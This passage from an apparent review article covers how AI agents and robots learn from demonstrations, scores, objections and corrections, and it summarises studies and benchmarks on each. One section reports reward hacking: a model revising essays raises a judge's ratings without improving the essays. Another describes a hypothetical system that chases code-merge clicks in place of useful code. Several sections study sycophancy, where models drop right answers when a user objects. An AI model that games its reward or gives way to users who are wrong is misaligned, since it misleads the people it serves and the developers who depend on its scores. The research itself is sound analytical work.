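If that explanation is right, language should lose its advantage when the teacher doesn't know which features matter. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, half of the teachers could see which objects were good, but not their colours, shapes or fills. Those who wrote messages had to point out positions, as in "top left the top 2 are negative", and such a message is of little use on the next level, where the objects are somewhere else. Hiding the features hardly affected the demonstrations. These are the results for the two levels of difficulty in that experiment:

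| Rule | Teacher sees the features | Teacher sees only which objects are good |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Both methods convey it | Both convey it in the end, but demonstration earns more points along the way |
| More complex | Language conveys it much better | Both convey it poorly, and demonstration earns more points |

Language works better than demonstration when the rule is complicated and the teacher can name the features it depends on. Demonstration is less affected when the teacher can't name them, but complicated rules are still hard to learn from it. Demonstration also moves work from the teacher to the learner. With the more complicated rules, demonstrators rated the game as easy, while the people watching them rated it as hard.

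These experiments are the best human evidence in this literature on how language and demonstration compare, but they leave out much of what a robot would face. The teachers could always perform the task themselves, and learners couldn't ask questions. Sumers and colleagues add that demonstration might do better for physical skills, such as dance or sport. Features hidden from the learner were also hidden from the teacher, whereas a robot's principal would often name a feature that the robot's camera can't make out. A sentence such as "the chipped one" would then fail too, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

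### Demonstrations meant as lessons

People may do a task differently when they know a learner is watching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she just does the task well, and pedagogic if she chooses a demonstration to teach the learner what she wants. A robot can assume that its demonstrator is either kind of person, and that assumption is its choice model for demonstrations.

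In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot sees her take the pavement. A literal robot that began with even odds concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3, because she would certainly have taken the pavement if the grass were forbidden and would have taken it half the time if it weren't. A pedagogic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden.

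If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. Once it has given the truth a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem can't raise that probability, whatever she does next. A literal robot facing a pedagogic person is only less confident than it could be, which is a milder mistake.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in any game where the human and robot share a payoff. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic person, $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and $U$ for how well a pair does. Then

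$$U(R_1,H_0) \le U(R_0,H_0) \le U(R_0,H_1) \le U(R_1,H_1).$$

The left inequality holds because the literal robot is, by definition, the best partner for a literal person. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The right one holds because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The left and middle inequalities together imply that a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person.

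The theorem compares the two mistakes, but it isn't enough to decide which robot to build. If everyone taught as the model assumes, the pedagogic robot would do at least as well as the other. To test the robots with real people's teaching, Milli and Dragan reanalysed demonstrations by 60 people from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Participants walked through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, past tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points when they stepped on it, which makes eight possible sets of rules. Some participants just played for points. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus for that person's points. These teachers visited more of the safe colours, and sometimes looped over safe tiles repeatedly.

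As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. This is surprising, because the pedagogic robot used a cognitive science model that had already been fitted to these same demonstrations.

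Part of the reason may be that some people who try to teach don't do it the way the model describes. The literal model fitted 89.7% of the people playing for points, but the pedagogic model fitted only 70.0% of those teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulation, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

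A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either alone, but a pedagogic robot that used it was no more accurate at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example. A person has goal A or goal B, and the robot starts with even odds. One signal comes only from people with goal A, another only from people with goal B, and a third is ambiguous. In their data, the ambiguous signal came once from someone with goal A and twice from someone with goal B. In the model that predicts behaviour better, both kinds of people give the ambiguous signal a third of the time, so the robot remains undecided. In a worse model, people with goal B give it two-thirds of the time. That is false, but it makes the robot favour B by two to one, which matches the data, because B was twice as common as A and the error happens to correct the robot's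 false starting odds. A designer who picks a choice model by how well it predicts people's behaviour may therefore not get the one that is best for inferring their goals.

Inferring what the teacher implied helped learners given written feedback but not those given demonstrations. The two studies differ in many ways, and the pragmatic learner used simple rules that its designers tuned to the task. Still, people routinely leave things unsaid in conversation, and they probably have much less practice at choosing a route to inform someone watching. In *Show or tell?*, where demonstrators had good reason to teach, three-quarters of the demonstrations simply earned the most points possible on the level.

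## Tests in which agents misread feedback

### Copying a partner who is wrong

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could watch someone else do a task and then carry on alone. The task was to enter five spheres in a circular order. The agent earned +1 for the first sphere it entered and for each later one that continued the order in either direction, and −1 for a wrong one. It followed its partner bot and lost points by doing so.

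The agent imitated its partner very well. In 1,000 test trials, every correct lap went in the direction the partner had shown. But when the partner showed a wrong route and vanished, the agent kept repeating that route alone. When the partner took the right route for half an episode and then switched to a wrong one, the agent switched too, although it had just earned points on the right one for 900 steps.

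The agent could have worked out the right order from the losses it observed. Five spheres have 12 possible orders if direction doesn't matter. Each −1 means that the two spheres the agent just travelled between are not neighbours. If the partner's first four moves are all wrong, only one of the 12 orders avoids all four. So an ideal agent would know the right order by the time it reached the fifth sphere, with a total of −3.

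An agent can therefore fail to correct a misread demonstration even when the score contains all the information it needs. During training, the partner's demonstrations never conflicted with the reward, so the agent had no chance to learn what a −1 means while a partner is in view. In an easier version of the task, with four spheres on a small flat field, the agent eventually learned to use the reward without the partner, by trying different orders and keeping one that earned reward. When Bhoopchand and colleagues made the worlds larger as the agent improved, it never learned to do this.

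For people to use scores to correct an agent's misreading of a demonstration, its training needs to include misleading demonstrations and scores that reveal the mistake. Even that may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained their gripper on ambiguous demonstrations followed by a reward, and it still chose the wrong object about as often on its second attempt as on its first.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with more varied partners. Some of these would need to have different goals, because clumsy partners alone probably wouldn't help. The agent already coped with partners whose movements were up to 30% noise, though it had never met one in training, because such partners still visit the spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues did not test the remedy on this agent, so how much it would reduce the copying is unknown.

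Examples in a prompt can mislead a language model in the same way. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which it asked for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then evaluated it. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but in every example it had asked something first. A current model would probably get this right, though the examples would be just as ambiguous.

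### Answering before the request is complete

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Lost in Conversation benchmark, on which Cook's team tested its models. In a typical problem, a boy called Jay needs 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The benchmark splits this into five messages. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the last mentions the melting. A model that answers after the fourth message will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour.

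In more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the request arrived one piece at a time. The 600 requests covered code, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, table captions and summaries. Lost information doesn't explain the drop, because models that received the same pieces in a single list scored 95.1% as well as they did on the original request.

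Laban and colleagues had each model try each request ten times, so they could separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. The score in a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could usually solve a problem given in pieces, but whether they did in any one run depended heavily on chance.

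Guessing early seems to be much of the reason models score lower when they receive a problem piece by piece. On code and maths, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The timing was not controlled, though, and whatever made a model answer early may also have affected its score. A test with GPT-4o is more convincing. When the simulated user ended the conversation by restating everything, the model scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the restatement. When it saw the same list at the beginning, it scored 90.9. The last message contained the whole problem in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own guesses.

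*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the drop to models misreading what users mean. It points out that the simulated users never object to a wrong assumption, whereas a person who heard "three hours" might well say "no, they melt". Laban and colleagues think their simulation is, if anything, too easy, since the model always has all the information by the end. Both could be right, in which case the drop would be smaller for users who correct mistakes and larger for those who forget to mention something.

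Some newer models have almost closed the gap for code, but none has done so elsewhere. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of Laban's tasks and ran them on eight models, including several from 2026. The average was 91.73% with the task in one message and 55.43% in pieces. On code, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nothing, while Gemma 4 fell from 92% to 76%. The table compares an OpenAI model from each study:

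| Task | GPT-4.1 (Laban), whole | GPT-4.1, in pieces | GPT-5.6 Luna (Chen), whole | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 70.7 | 95.2 | 76.7 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 86.5 | 41.4 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 94.4 | 43.0 |

Laban and colleagues accept a right answer at any point in a conversation, while Chen and colleagues mark only the last reply, so Chen's scoring is a little harsher. Chen's database figures also look odd, because five of the eight models, apparently from four different companies judging by their names, scored between 42% and 43%. Models of such different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something in the test limited them all.

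Training can remove much of the loss, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. Each model first imitated conversations in which the assistant held back its answer or asked for a missing detail until it had everything. This stage alone made the models hold back too much. Then one copy of the model read the pieces of the request as a conversation, another read them as a single list, and the first learned to match the second's probabilities for each word of the answer. Unlike Co-Reyes and colleagues' expert, the second copy has no information that the first lacks.

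When maths requests came in pieces, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage of training and 71.7% after both, matching its score on the single list. Across the five models, the training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. Before any training, Phi-4 scored 38.5% on database queries in pieces and 85.0% on the single list. After the maths training and a short round of practice on at most 201 database examples, it scored 82.2% on the queries in pieces. Chen, Wu and Leskovec take such results as a sign that the models had learned something general about requests that arrive in pieces. The simulated users were cooperative and didn't change their minds. In one small test, the user gave false values and corrected them later, and the trained Llama model did about as well as before.

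*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on whole simulated conversations and rewards the model for abstaining as well as for answering correctly.

### Giving way to a mistaken objection

A user who says only "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" gives the model no new information, unlike one who supplies a missing fact. Researchers use challenges like this to test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that chat models in earlier tests dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

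How much should an objection count? Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and that the user objects to 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

When the user objects, the model should become less sure but keep its answer. Out of 100 such answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the user objects to 18 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. A model that changes its answer after every objection loses 18 right answers and corrects at most 8 wrong ones, leaving at most 80 right.

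An objection from this user divides the odds that the answer is right by four. If only one other answer is possible, the model should switch if it was less than 80% sure before the objection. If the user then repeats "are you sure?", the model's confidence should not drop further, because she has no new evidence. If a second person with the same habits checked independently and also objected, a model that started out 90% sure should be 36% sure.

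The right response therefore depends on how sure the model was, which complicates the tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that how often a model changes its answers depends on both the user's influence and how firmly the model held its original answer. Suppose two models both treat this user's objections exactly as the formula says. One drops from 95% to 83% confidence and keeps its answer, while the other drops from 60% to 27% and switches. A test that counted switches would classify the second model as sycophantic, though both give the user's word the same weight.

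A test that counts only abandoned right answers would also give full marks to a model that ignored all feedback. Two papers also count the wrong answers that a challenge corrected, and their results differ. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges make models abandon right answers but don't correct wrong ones, and that asking the question again doesn't correct them either. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that a challenge helps a model correct itself if the model may reason before it replies, and that the trade-off between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones depends on how much the model may write.

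The standard challenge in the widely used SycEval benchmark, which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that it is probably wrong and demands a "CONCISE response!!!". If short replies cause models to give in when challenged, some of the sycophancy that SycEval measures comes from the demand for brevity. To separate these influences, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* includes versions without that demand or without the exclamation marks, and one in which the user also names a wrong answer.

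Training can increase or reduce sycophancy. *Not One Belief* cites one study that traced sycophancy partly to human raters who preferred answers that agreed with them, and another in which fine-tuning on simple artificial examples reduced it. Reducing it crudely can make a model resist valid objections too, without making it any better at judging which objections are valid. *Room to Reconsider* describes an analysis in which the internal direction associated with sycophancy also affected agreement with users who were right, and its own experiments extend this to self-correction.

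The training with hints described earlier could make things worse. In those conversations the teacher speaks only when the answer is wrong, so the chance of an objection to a right answer is zero. If zero replaces 0.2 in the formula, the model's confidence after an objection is also zero, however sure it was before. That inference is correct for that teacher, but with a user who is sometimes mistaken, the model would give in to every objection, including the wrong ones. A teacher that objected to some right answers during training would give the model a reason to check.

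### When the user says what she wants

The 69% calculation treats the user as someone who could be wrong about a fact she didn't create, but she sets her own goal. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that she wants the white mug, and she says "I wanted the green one". She might say that 80% of the time if she wanted the green mug, but perhaps only one time in a hundred, through a slip of the tongue, if she wanted the white one. With those numbers, the robot's confidence in the white mug falls from 90% to about 10%.

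The robot's 90% confidence that the user wanted the white mug was only a guess, so under Bayes' theorem her own statement easily outweighs it. She may also have changed her mind. If so, the robot wasn't wrong before, but its evidence is about a goal she no longer has, and weighing that evidence against her new request would be a mistake even if it was accurate.

### Raising the score instead of the quality

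An agent can read every score as its principal intends and still serve her badly if it pursues the score itself. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Jane Pan and colleagues had a language model revise essays in response to ratings and comments from another copy of the model. The ratings diverged from human judgements, so a higher rating no longer meant a better essay. The size of the gap depended on the size of the model and on whether the writer and the judge shared a conversation history.

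Models can do this without being trained to, and their weights don't change while it happens. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kwon and colleagues' finding that models in a conversation mostly ignore scores. The essay judge also wrote comments, and the writer and judge were the same model with the same preferences, so the writer could satisfy the judge without using the scores.

Random errors in the scores would not be enough to make the essays worse. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an error that varies as much as the quality does, and the agent keeps the best-scored of ten attempts. On average, half of the apparent improvement is luck and half is real, so quality still rises. Quality falls only if the judge consistently rewards something that harms the essay, such as padding or flattery, so that each round of revision adds more of it.

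Shah and colleagues describe a more extreme, hypothetical case. Programmers approve an AI system's code by clicking a "merge" button, and the system comes to pursue the clicks instead of useful code. As long as good code is the easiest way to get clicks, nobody can tell which goal the system has. They call the details of the story implausible and use it to illustrate how a harmless-looking proxy could become dangerous in a much more capable system.

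The training with maths hints avoids this problem because a program marks the final answer, so pleasing the teacher brings no reward. For an essay or a kitchen errand, the reward has to come from the principal's own opinion of the result.

### Applying a correction too widely or too narrowly

*RLVF* (2024), by Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, found that a model with a remark like "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its prompt tends to apply it where it isn't relevant, so a colleague's birthday message might lose its emojis too. Their remedy generates sample requests to which the remark applies and others to which it doesn't, then fine-tunes the model to follow the remark for the first group and behave as before for the second. Compared with putting the remark in the prompt, this reduced overgeneralisation by 30% and followed the remark about as well where it applied. The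 method isn't in-context adaptation, because it changes the model's weights for each new remark.

An agent can also misjudge how long a remark applies. Chen and colleagues tested models with simulated users who proposed a change halfway through a task and then either accepted or rejected it. In one example, a user is buying 4 bags, considers buying 2, and decides to stay with 4. The price should still be $300, but a model that treats the idea as an instruction answers $150.

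These are the average results for the eight models:

| Conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Request arrives in pieces | 55.43% |
| Same, plus two questions that clarify a detail | 51.00% |
| Same, plus a change that the user accepts | 49.88% |
| Same, plus a change that the user rejects | 47.37% |

Accuracy drops 8 points after a rejected change, but the results with clarifying questions show that any extra conversation accounts for more than half of that drop. The single-message results are cleaner because the model had no earlier replies of its own to confuse it. Accuracy was 91.73% when the message contained only the task and 84.21% when it also contained a proposal and its rejection, although the request was the same in every respect that mattered.

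Many of the new errors contained details that the user had rejected or replaced. An agent that acts on a rejected detail applies a remark too widely, and one that keeps a replaced detail applies the correction too narrowly. In the code tasks, the change was a new name for the function. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% when the task came in pieces without any change and 44% when the user had accepted a new name, although clarifying questions alone had already lowered its score to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% with or without the new name, but clarifying questions lowered its score to 58%. The weakness therefore varies a good deal between models, and a better average wouldn't guarantee that a given model handles a given kind of remark.

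Chen and colleagues also tried to remove it through training. Their method resembles that of Chen, Wu and Leskovec, except that the teacher receives the task as it stands after the user's decision, without any change the user rejected. The method raised accuracy by an average of 10.81 points across four models and four kinds of task.

A principal rarely says how broadly a remark applies, so a robot told "not that mug" has to ask her or wait to see what she does next time. Asking about every remark would be tiresome, so the robot needs some sense of which mistakes about scope matter.

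### Which mistakes anyone would notice

Agents make a particular kind of error when they learn from choices between options, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. Alice's assistant learns how she books flights from two past choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, which was at night and cost more than one of the alternatives. She dislikes stops most of all, and also dislikes night flights and high prices. But her choices fit just as well if she likes night flights and high prices but dislikes stops even more strongly. An assistant that adopts the second explanation books her the flight she would like least.

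Alice would notice at once. The assistant could have noticed before booking, by checking whether other explanations also fitted her two choices and asking her about the price. Each signal differs in this respect:

| Signal | Error it invites | Would the agent notice? | Would the principal notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Copying something incidental, such as a position or a route | Only if something contradicts the demonstration and it has learned to check | When the surroundings change |
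| Preference | Crediting the wrong difference between the options | Yes, if it keeps track of every goal that fits | When it next chooses for her |
| Score | Raising the score without improving the result | Probably not, as its score is going up | If she examines the result afresh |
| Bare objection | Dropping a right answer | If it has room to check | Rarely, as she thought it was wrong |
| Correction in words | Applying it too widely or too narrowly | Only if it considers other readings | Quickly if too narrow, perhaps never if too wide |
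| Request in pieces | Guessing the missing details | Yes, since it can tell what it hasn't been told | She sees a wrong answer, though not always the guess behind it |

A principal can more easily notice that a robot has applied a correction too narrowly than too widely. When the correction is applied too narrowly, the robot repeats the mistake, which annoys her, and she corrects it again. But if she once said "not that mug" because it was dirty, she may never learn that the robot has avoided that mug ever since, because it keeps bringing her other good mugs.

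Misreadings of a bare objection are even harder to catch. When a model abandons a right answer, the user gets the answer she expected and stops complaining, so the correction appears to have worked. She will probably rate the conversation highly. If developers then train on such ratings, they reward the model for giving way, which seems to be one of the ways that models acquired the habit.

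## Corrections from real users to robots and chat assistants

Developers can also train on the whole exchange that led up to a rating, including every correction. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, using exchanges in which 35 people who were neither researchers nor engineers taught simulated robots by typing to them.

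Each session began with an assigned robot and task, such as getting a robot dog to sit and give a high-five. The user typed an instruction, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote a few lines of code that defined a reward. A planning program found movements that scored well on that reward, and the user watched them in a simulation. If the robot did the wrong thing, she typed a correction in her own words. She decided whether the robot had succeeded, and the session counted as a failure after seven unsuccessful tries. The study covered five kinds of robot and 78 tasks.

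What she typed did not change the model's weights during the session. Liang and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on 299 successful sessions so that future users would need fewer corrections. The corrections within a session and the fine-tuning across sessions are the two loops of meta-learning, with people giving the corrections instead of the script that Co-Reyes and colleagues used.

### Predicting the rest of the session

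A session is a sequence

$$P,\ h_0,\ c_0,\ h_1,\ c_1,\ \ldots,\ h_T,\ c_T,\ r,$$

where $P$ is a description of the robot and its commands, $h_t$ is the person's message, $c_t$ is the code the model wrote in reply, and $r$ marks success. Fine-tuning gives the model the beginning of a successful session and trains it to predict everything that followed, including the person's later messages. The model therefore learns an implicit choice model, because it has to predict what somebody will say on seeing a particular movement.

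When a new person uses the system, the model works as follows:

1. After each message, it samples eight possible continuations of the session.
2. It keeps the continuations that reach an end within a length limit. The training sessions all succeeded, so a continuation that ends counts as a predicted success.
3. It picks the continuation with the fewest messages and sends the robot only the first piece of code from it.
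4. When the person replies, it starts again with her real message in place of the predicted one.

If none of the eight continuations ends, the model picks one at random. Engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control, and Liang and colleagues call their version LMPC-Rollouts. They compared it with LMPC-Skip, which they trained on the same sessions to predict the final, successful code directly, without predicting the person's messages. They also tried adding similar past sessions to the untrained model's prompt.

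The table gives results on 27 tasks that the team kept out of training. The third column, calculated from the first two, is the share of sessions that succeeded after the first reply failed.

| Model | Succeeded | Succeeded on first reply | Recovered after a failed first reply | Messages per successful session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained PaLM 2 | 39.4% | 17.5% | 27% | 2.4 |
| With similar sessions in the prompt | 51.9% | 27.9% | 33% | 2.0 |
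| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 31% | 1.6 |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 48% | 1.9 |

Liang and colleagues report that corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9, but their count includes the opening instruction, so the number of corrections per successful session fell from 1.4 to 0.9. Part of that drop came from the trained model getting the task right on its first reply more often. First replies accounted for 17.3 of the 26.9 points that LMPC-Rollouts gained.

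The recovery rates are better evidence that LMPC-Rollouts learned to use corrections. It recovered nearly half of the sessions that began badly, even though these were probably harder on average than the untrained model's failures, since LMPC-Rollouts had already succeeded at more of the easy tasks. LMPC-Skip learned from the same sessions but recovered little better than the untrained model, which suggests that LMPC-Rollouts did better because it learned to predict the person's side of the conversation. Each model had a median of only four sessions per task, or roughly a hundred on the unseen tasks, so the seven-point gap in overall success between the two trained models could be due to chance.

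The skill also carried over to unfamiliar robots. After training on three kinds of robot, LMPC-Rollouts beat the untrained model by 31.5 points on two other kinds, which use different commands. On eight tasks with real robots, it raised the success rate from 54% to 75%, and successful sessions still took 2.9 messages on average. A second round of fine-tuning, on sessions with the improved model, brought no further gain.

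These people were teaching the robot somebody else's task, so most of what they typed was about how the robot should move. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a model can learn what a particular person wants.

### Corrections spoken while the robot moves

A person watching a robot may want to correct it before it finishes. In *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections*, Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues present LILAC, a system in which the person steers a robot arm with a joystick while giving it instructions in words. The arm's hand can move and turn in six ways but the joystick has only two axes, so LILAC uses the person's instruction and the positions of the objects to choose which movements the axes control.

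In their example, she asks the arm to put "the thing on the white table" in a basket, but the joystick steers it towards a cup instead of the banana she wants. After she says "No, on the left!", pushing the joystick left moves the arm left. Once she has the banana, she presses a button to return the joystick to the movements for the original task.

LILAC gives her a way to move left, and she supplies the goal by steering, so the system never infers that she wanted the banana. The button also sets how long the correction applies, which an agent would otherwise have to infer. Because the person supplies both the goal and the duration, two hours of demonstrations were enough to train the system. It saves further data by ignoring the objects when a correction doesn't mention any, which works for "on the left" but would fail for "the green one next to it".

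Five people, three of whom had operated robots remotely before, tried LILAC while an assistant typed what they said. They succeeded more often with LILAC than with the same system without corrections. Their success rate was only slightly higher than when they steered the arm directly, but their joystick movements were smoother with LILAC. The study was too small to show much more than that LILAC is usable.

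In Shi, Hu and colleagues' *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), a two-armed robot works by itself unless a person interrupts. A high-level policy uses camera images to issue a short instruction every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy turns the instruction into movement. If something goes wrong, the person says "stop" and then, for example, "move a bit to the left". This correction replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the low-level policy carries it out.

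The high-level policy then takes over again. It chooses its next instruction from a few recent images, and her words are not among its inputs, so her correction affects later steps only through what the cameras can see. Suppose she says "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag", which is one of the paper's examples. The robot can add a scoop, but nothing she said tells the high-level policy to do the same for the next bag. Her words change the robot's behaviour at once, but the robot hasn't learned anything about her goal. (The adapter in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* might carry a correction over to later steps, since corrections are among its inputs.)

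Any lasting change comes from fine-tuning. The system saves each correction along with the images, starting two seconds before the interruption because people react late. The researchers then train the high-level policy to issue the same sentences itself, and leave the low-level policy alone. They measured success at each stage of three tasks, with 20 trials per condition. These are the gains over the original robot, in percentage points:

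| Task | While a person corrects the robot | After fine-tuning, with nobody helping |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Making a bag of trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

A gain of 15 points is only three trials out of 20, so the smaller gains are uncertain. But the robot's behaviour also changed in ways that fit the explanation. After fine-tuning, the high-level policy output the command "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag, and it directed the sponge to parts of the plate the robot used to miss.

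Those corrections are about method and would help anyone, but the request for more M&M's is a preference. The saved data don't distinguish the two, because they include what the robot saw and what the person said but not who said it. If enough people who like sweets taught the robot, it might start giving everyone extra M&M's. Shi, Hu and colleagues don't test for this.

### How often people correct chat assistants

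Chat assistants have received far more feedback from people pursuing their own goals than robots have. One large source is WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. In *WildFeedback* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. It found dissatisfaction in 9.1% of them and satisfaction in 3.7%. The paper's overall figure, 12.8%, is the sum of the two, so it seems to count conversations with both signals twice.

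In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 179 follow-up messages from 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of them. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

Both studies drew on the same collection, so the difference must come mainly from what they counted and how they found it. Liu, Zhang and Choi count a message as negative feedback if the user rephrases a request or asks for something the answer left out, such as labels on the axis of a chart. Many people would call that continuing the task. But programs miss a lot of feedback. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had marked, even with an improved prompt. The WildFeedback figure is therefore probably too low, while Liu, Zhang and Choi's figure rests on 34 conversations and a very broad definition. People also find dissatisfaction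 hard to judge. Human readers' agreement with each other was moderate, about the same as GPT-4's agreement with them (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Liu, Zhang and Choi sort negative feedback by how much information it gives the assistant. A user may rephrase the request, object without explaining, object and say what to change, or ask for missing information. In WildFeedback, dissatisfied users mostly asked for revisions or complained about factual errors, and complained less often about style.

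Corrections also differ in whether they would apply to anyone else. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They had a Gemini model judge whether each piece of negative feedback contained something useful to everyone who might ask the same question, and the model classified 47.9% as useful in this way. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. The remaining 52.1% includes both personal wishes like the vegan one and remarks too vague to act on, so the share of corrections that reveal a personal goal is smaller.

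The recipe user may have wanted a vegan recipe all along and forgotten to say so, or she may have thought of it only when she saw the cheese. In the first case the assistant should add the new detail to the earlier ones, and in the second it may have to discard some of them. Neither study's categories separate these cases, and neither study counts how often a correction contradicts the original request. Chen and colleagues' tests with simulated users show that the distinction matters, but they don't measure how often real users change their minds.

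Even praise can mislead a developer. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In some of the conversations they read, users praised the assistant for complying with requests it should have refused. The praise was sincere and correctly showed what those users wanted, but training on it would be a mistake because it would make the assistant more compliant with everyone.

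### Whether the corrections improved answers

The logs contain the assistant's next reply after each complaint, so researchers can check whether the complaint immediately led to a better answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, to compare each new reply with the one the user had complained about. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement. The new reply scored higher 58% of the time in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people try out and compare models, and 74% of the time in WildChat. Most of the LMSYS replies came from a 13-billion-parameter model and the WildChat replies from 2023 versions of GPT, so current assistants may do better.

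Liu, Zhang and Choi then had a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, write two answers to each request, one from the request alone and one with the old answer and the complaint in view. A reward model scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time, and 19% of the time if it didn't see the complaint. They also fine-tuned two small models on each kind of answer. Training on answers that used the complaint gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but lower scores in all four on a benchmark of longer, more complex ones. In the worst case, a Mistral model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to look for unspoken wishes in requests that were already clear.

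*WildFeedback* reports better results. Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new answer to match. They then trained three small models to prefer the new answers to the ones that had dissatisfied users. One of the models, Phi 3, rose from 15.4% to 32.4% on a benchmark of hard technical questions. But the same model reached 30.5% when trained on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, without user feedback, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model and the feedback added about two points. For Qwen 2, the feedback version did slightly worse than the ordinary one on two of the four benchmark scores, although it had a clearer advantage when Qwen wrote its own training answers.

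Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such studies underrate feedback because the judges can't recognise a good correction. They took 1,000 real complaints, after removing the personal ones, and had two models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better revision. It chose the fixed answer in 34% of the cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen.

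The weak point is the check for whether a problem was fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did this check, and on real complaints its verdicts matched a human's only a little better than chance (0.24 on the same scale), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the check. In a cleaner version, the team planted errors in good answers, and the check's verdicts closely matched people's (0.81). The judge still chose the repaired answer only 55% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions.

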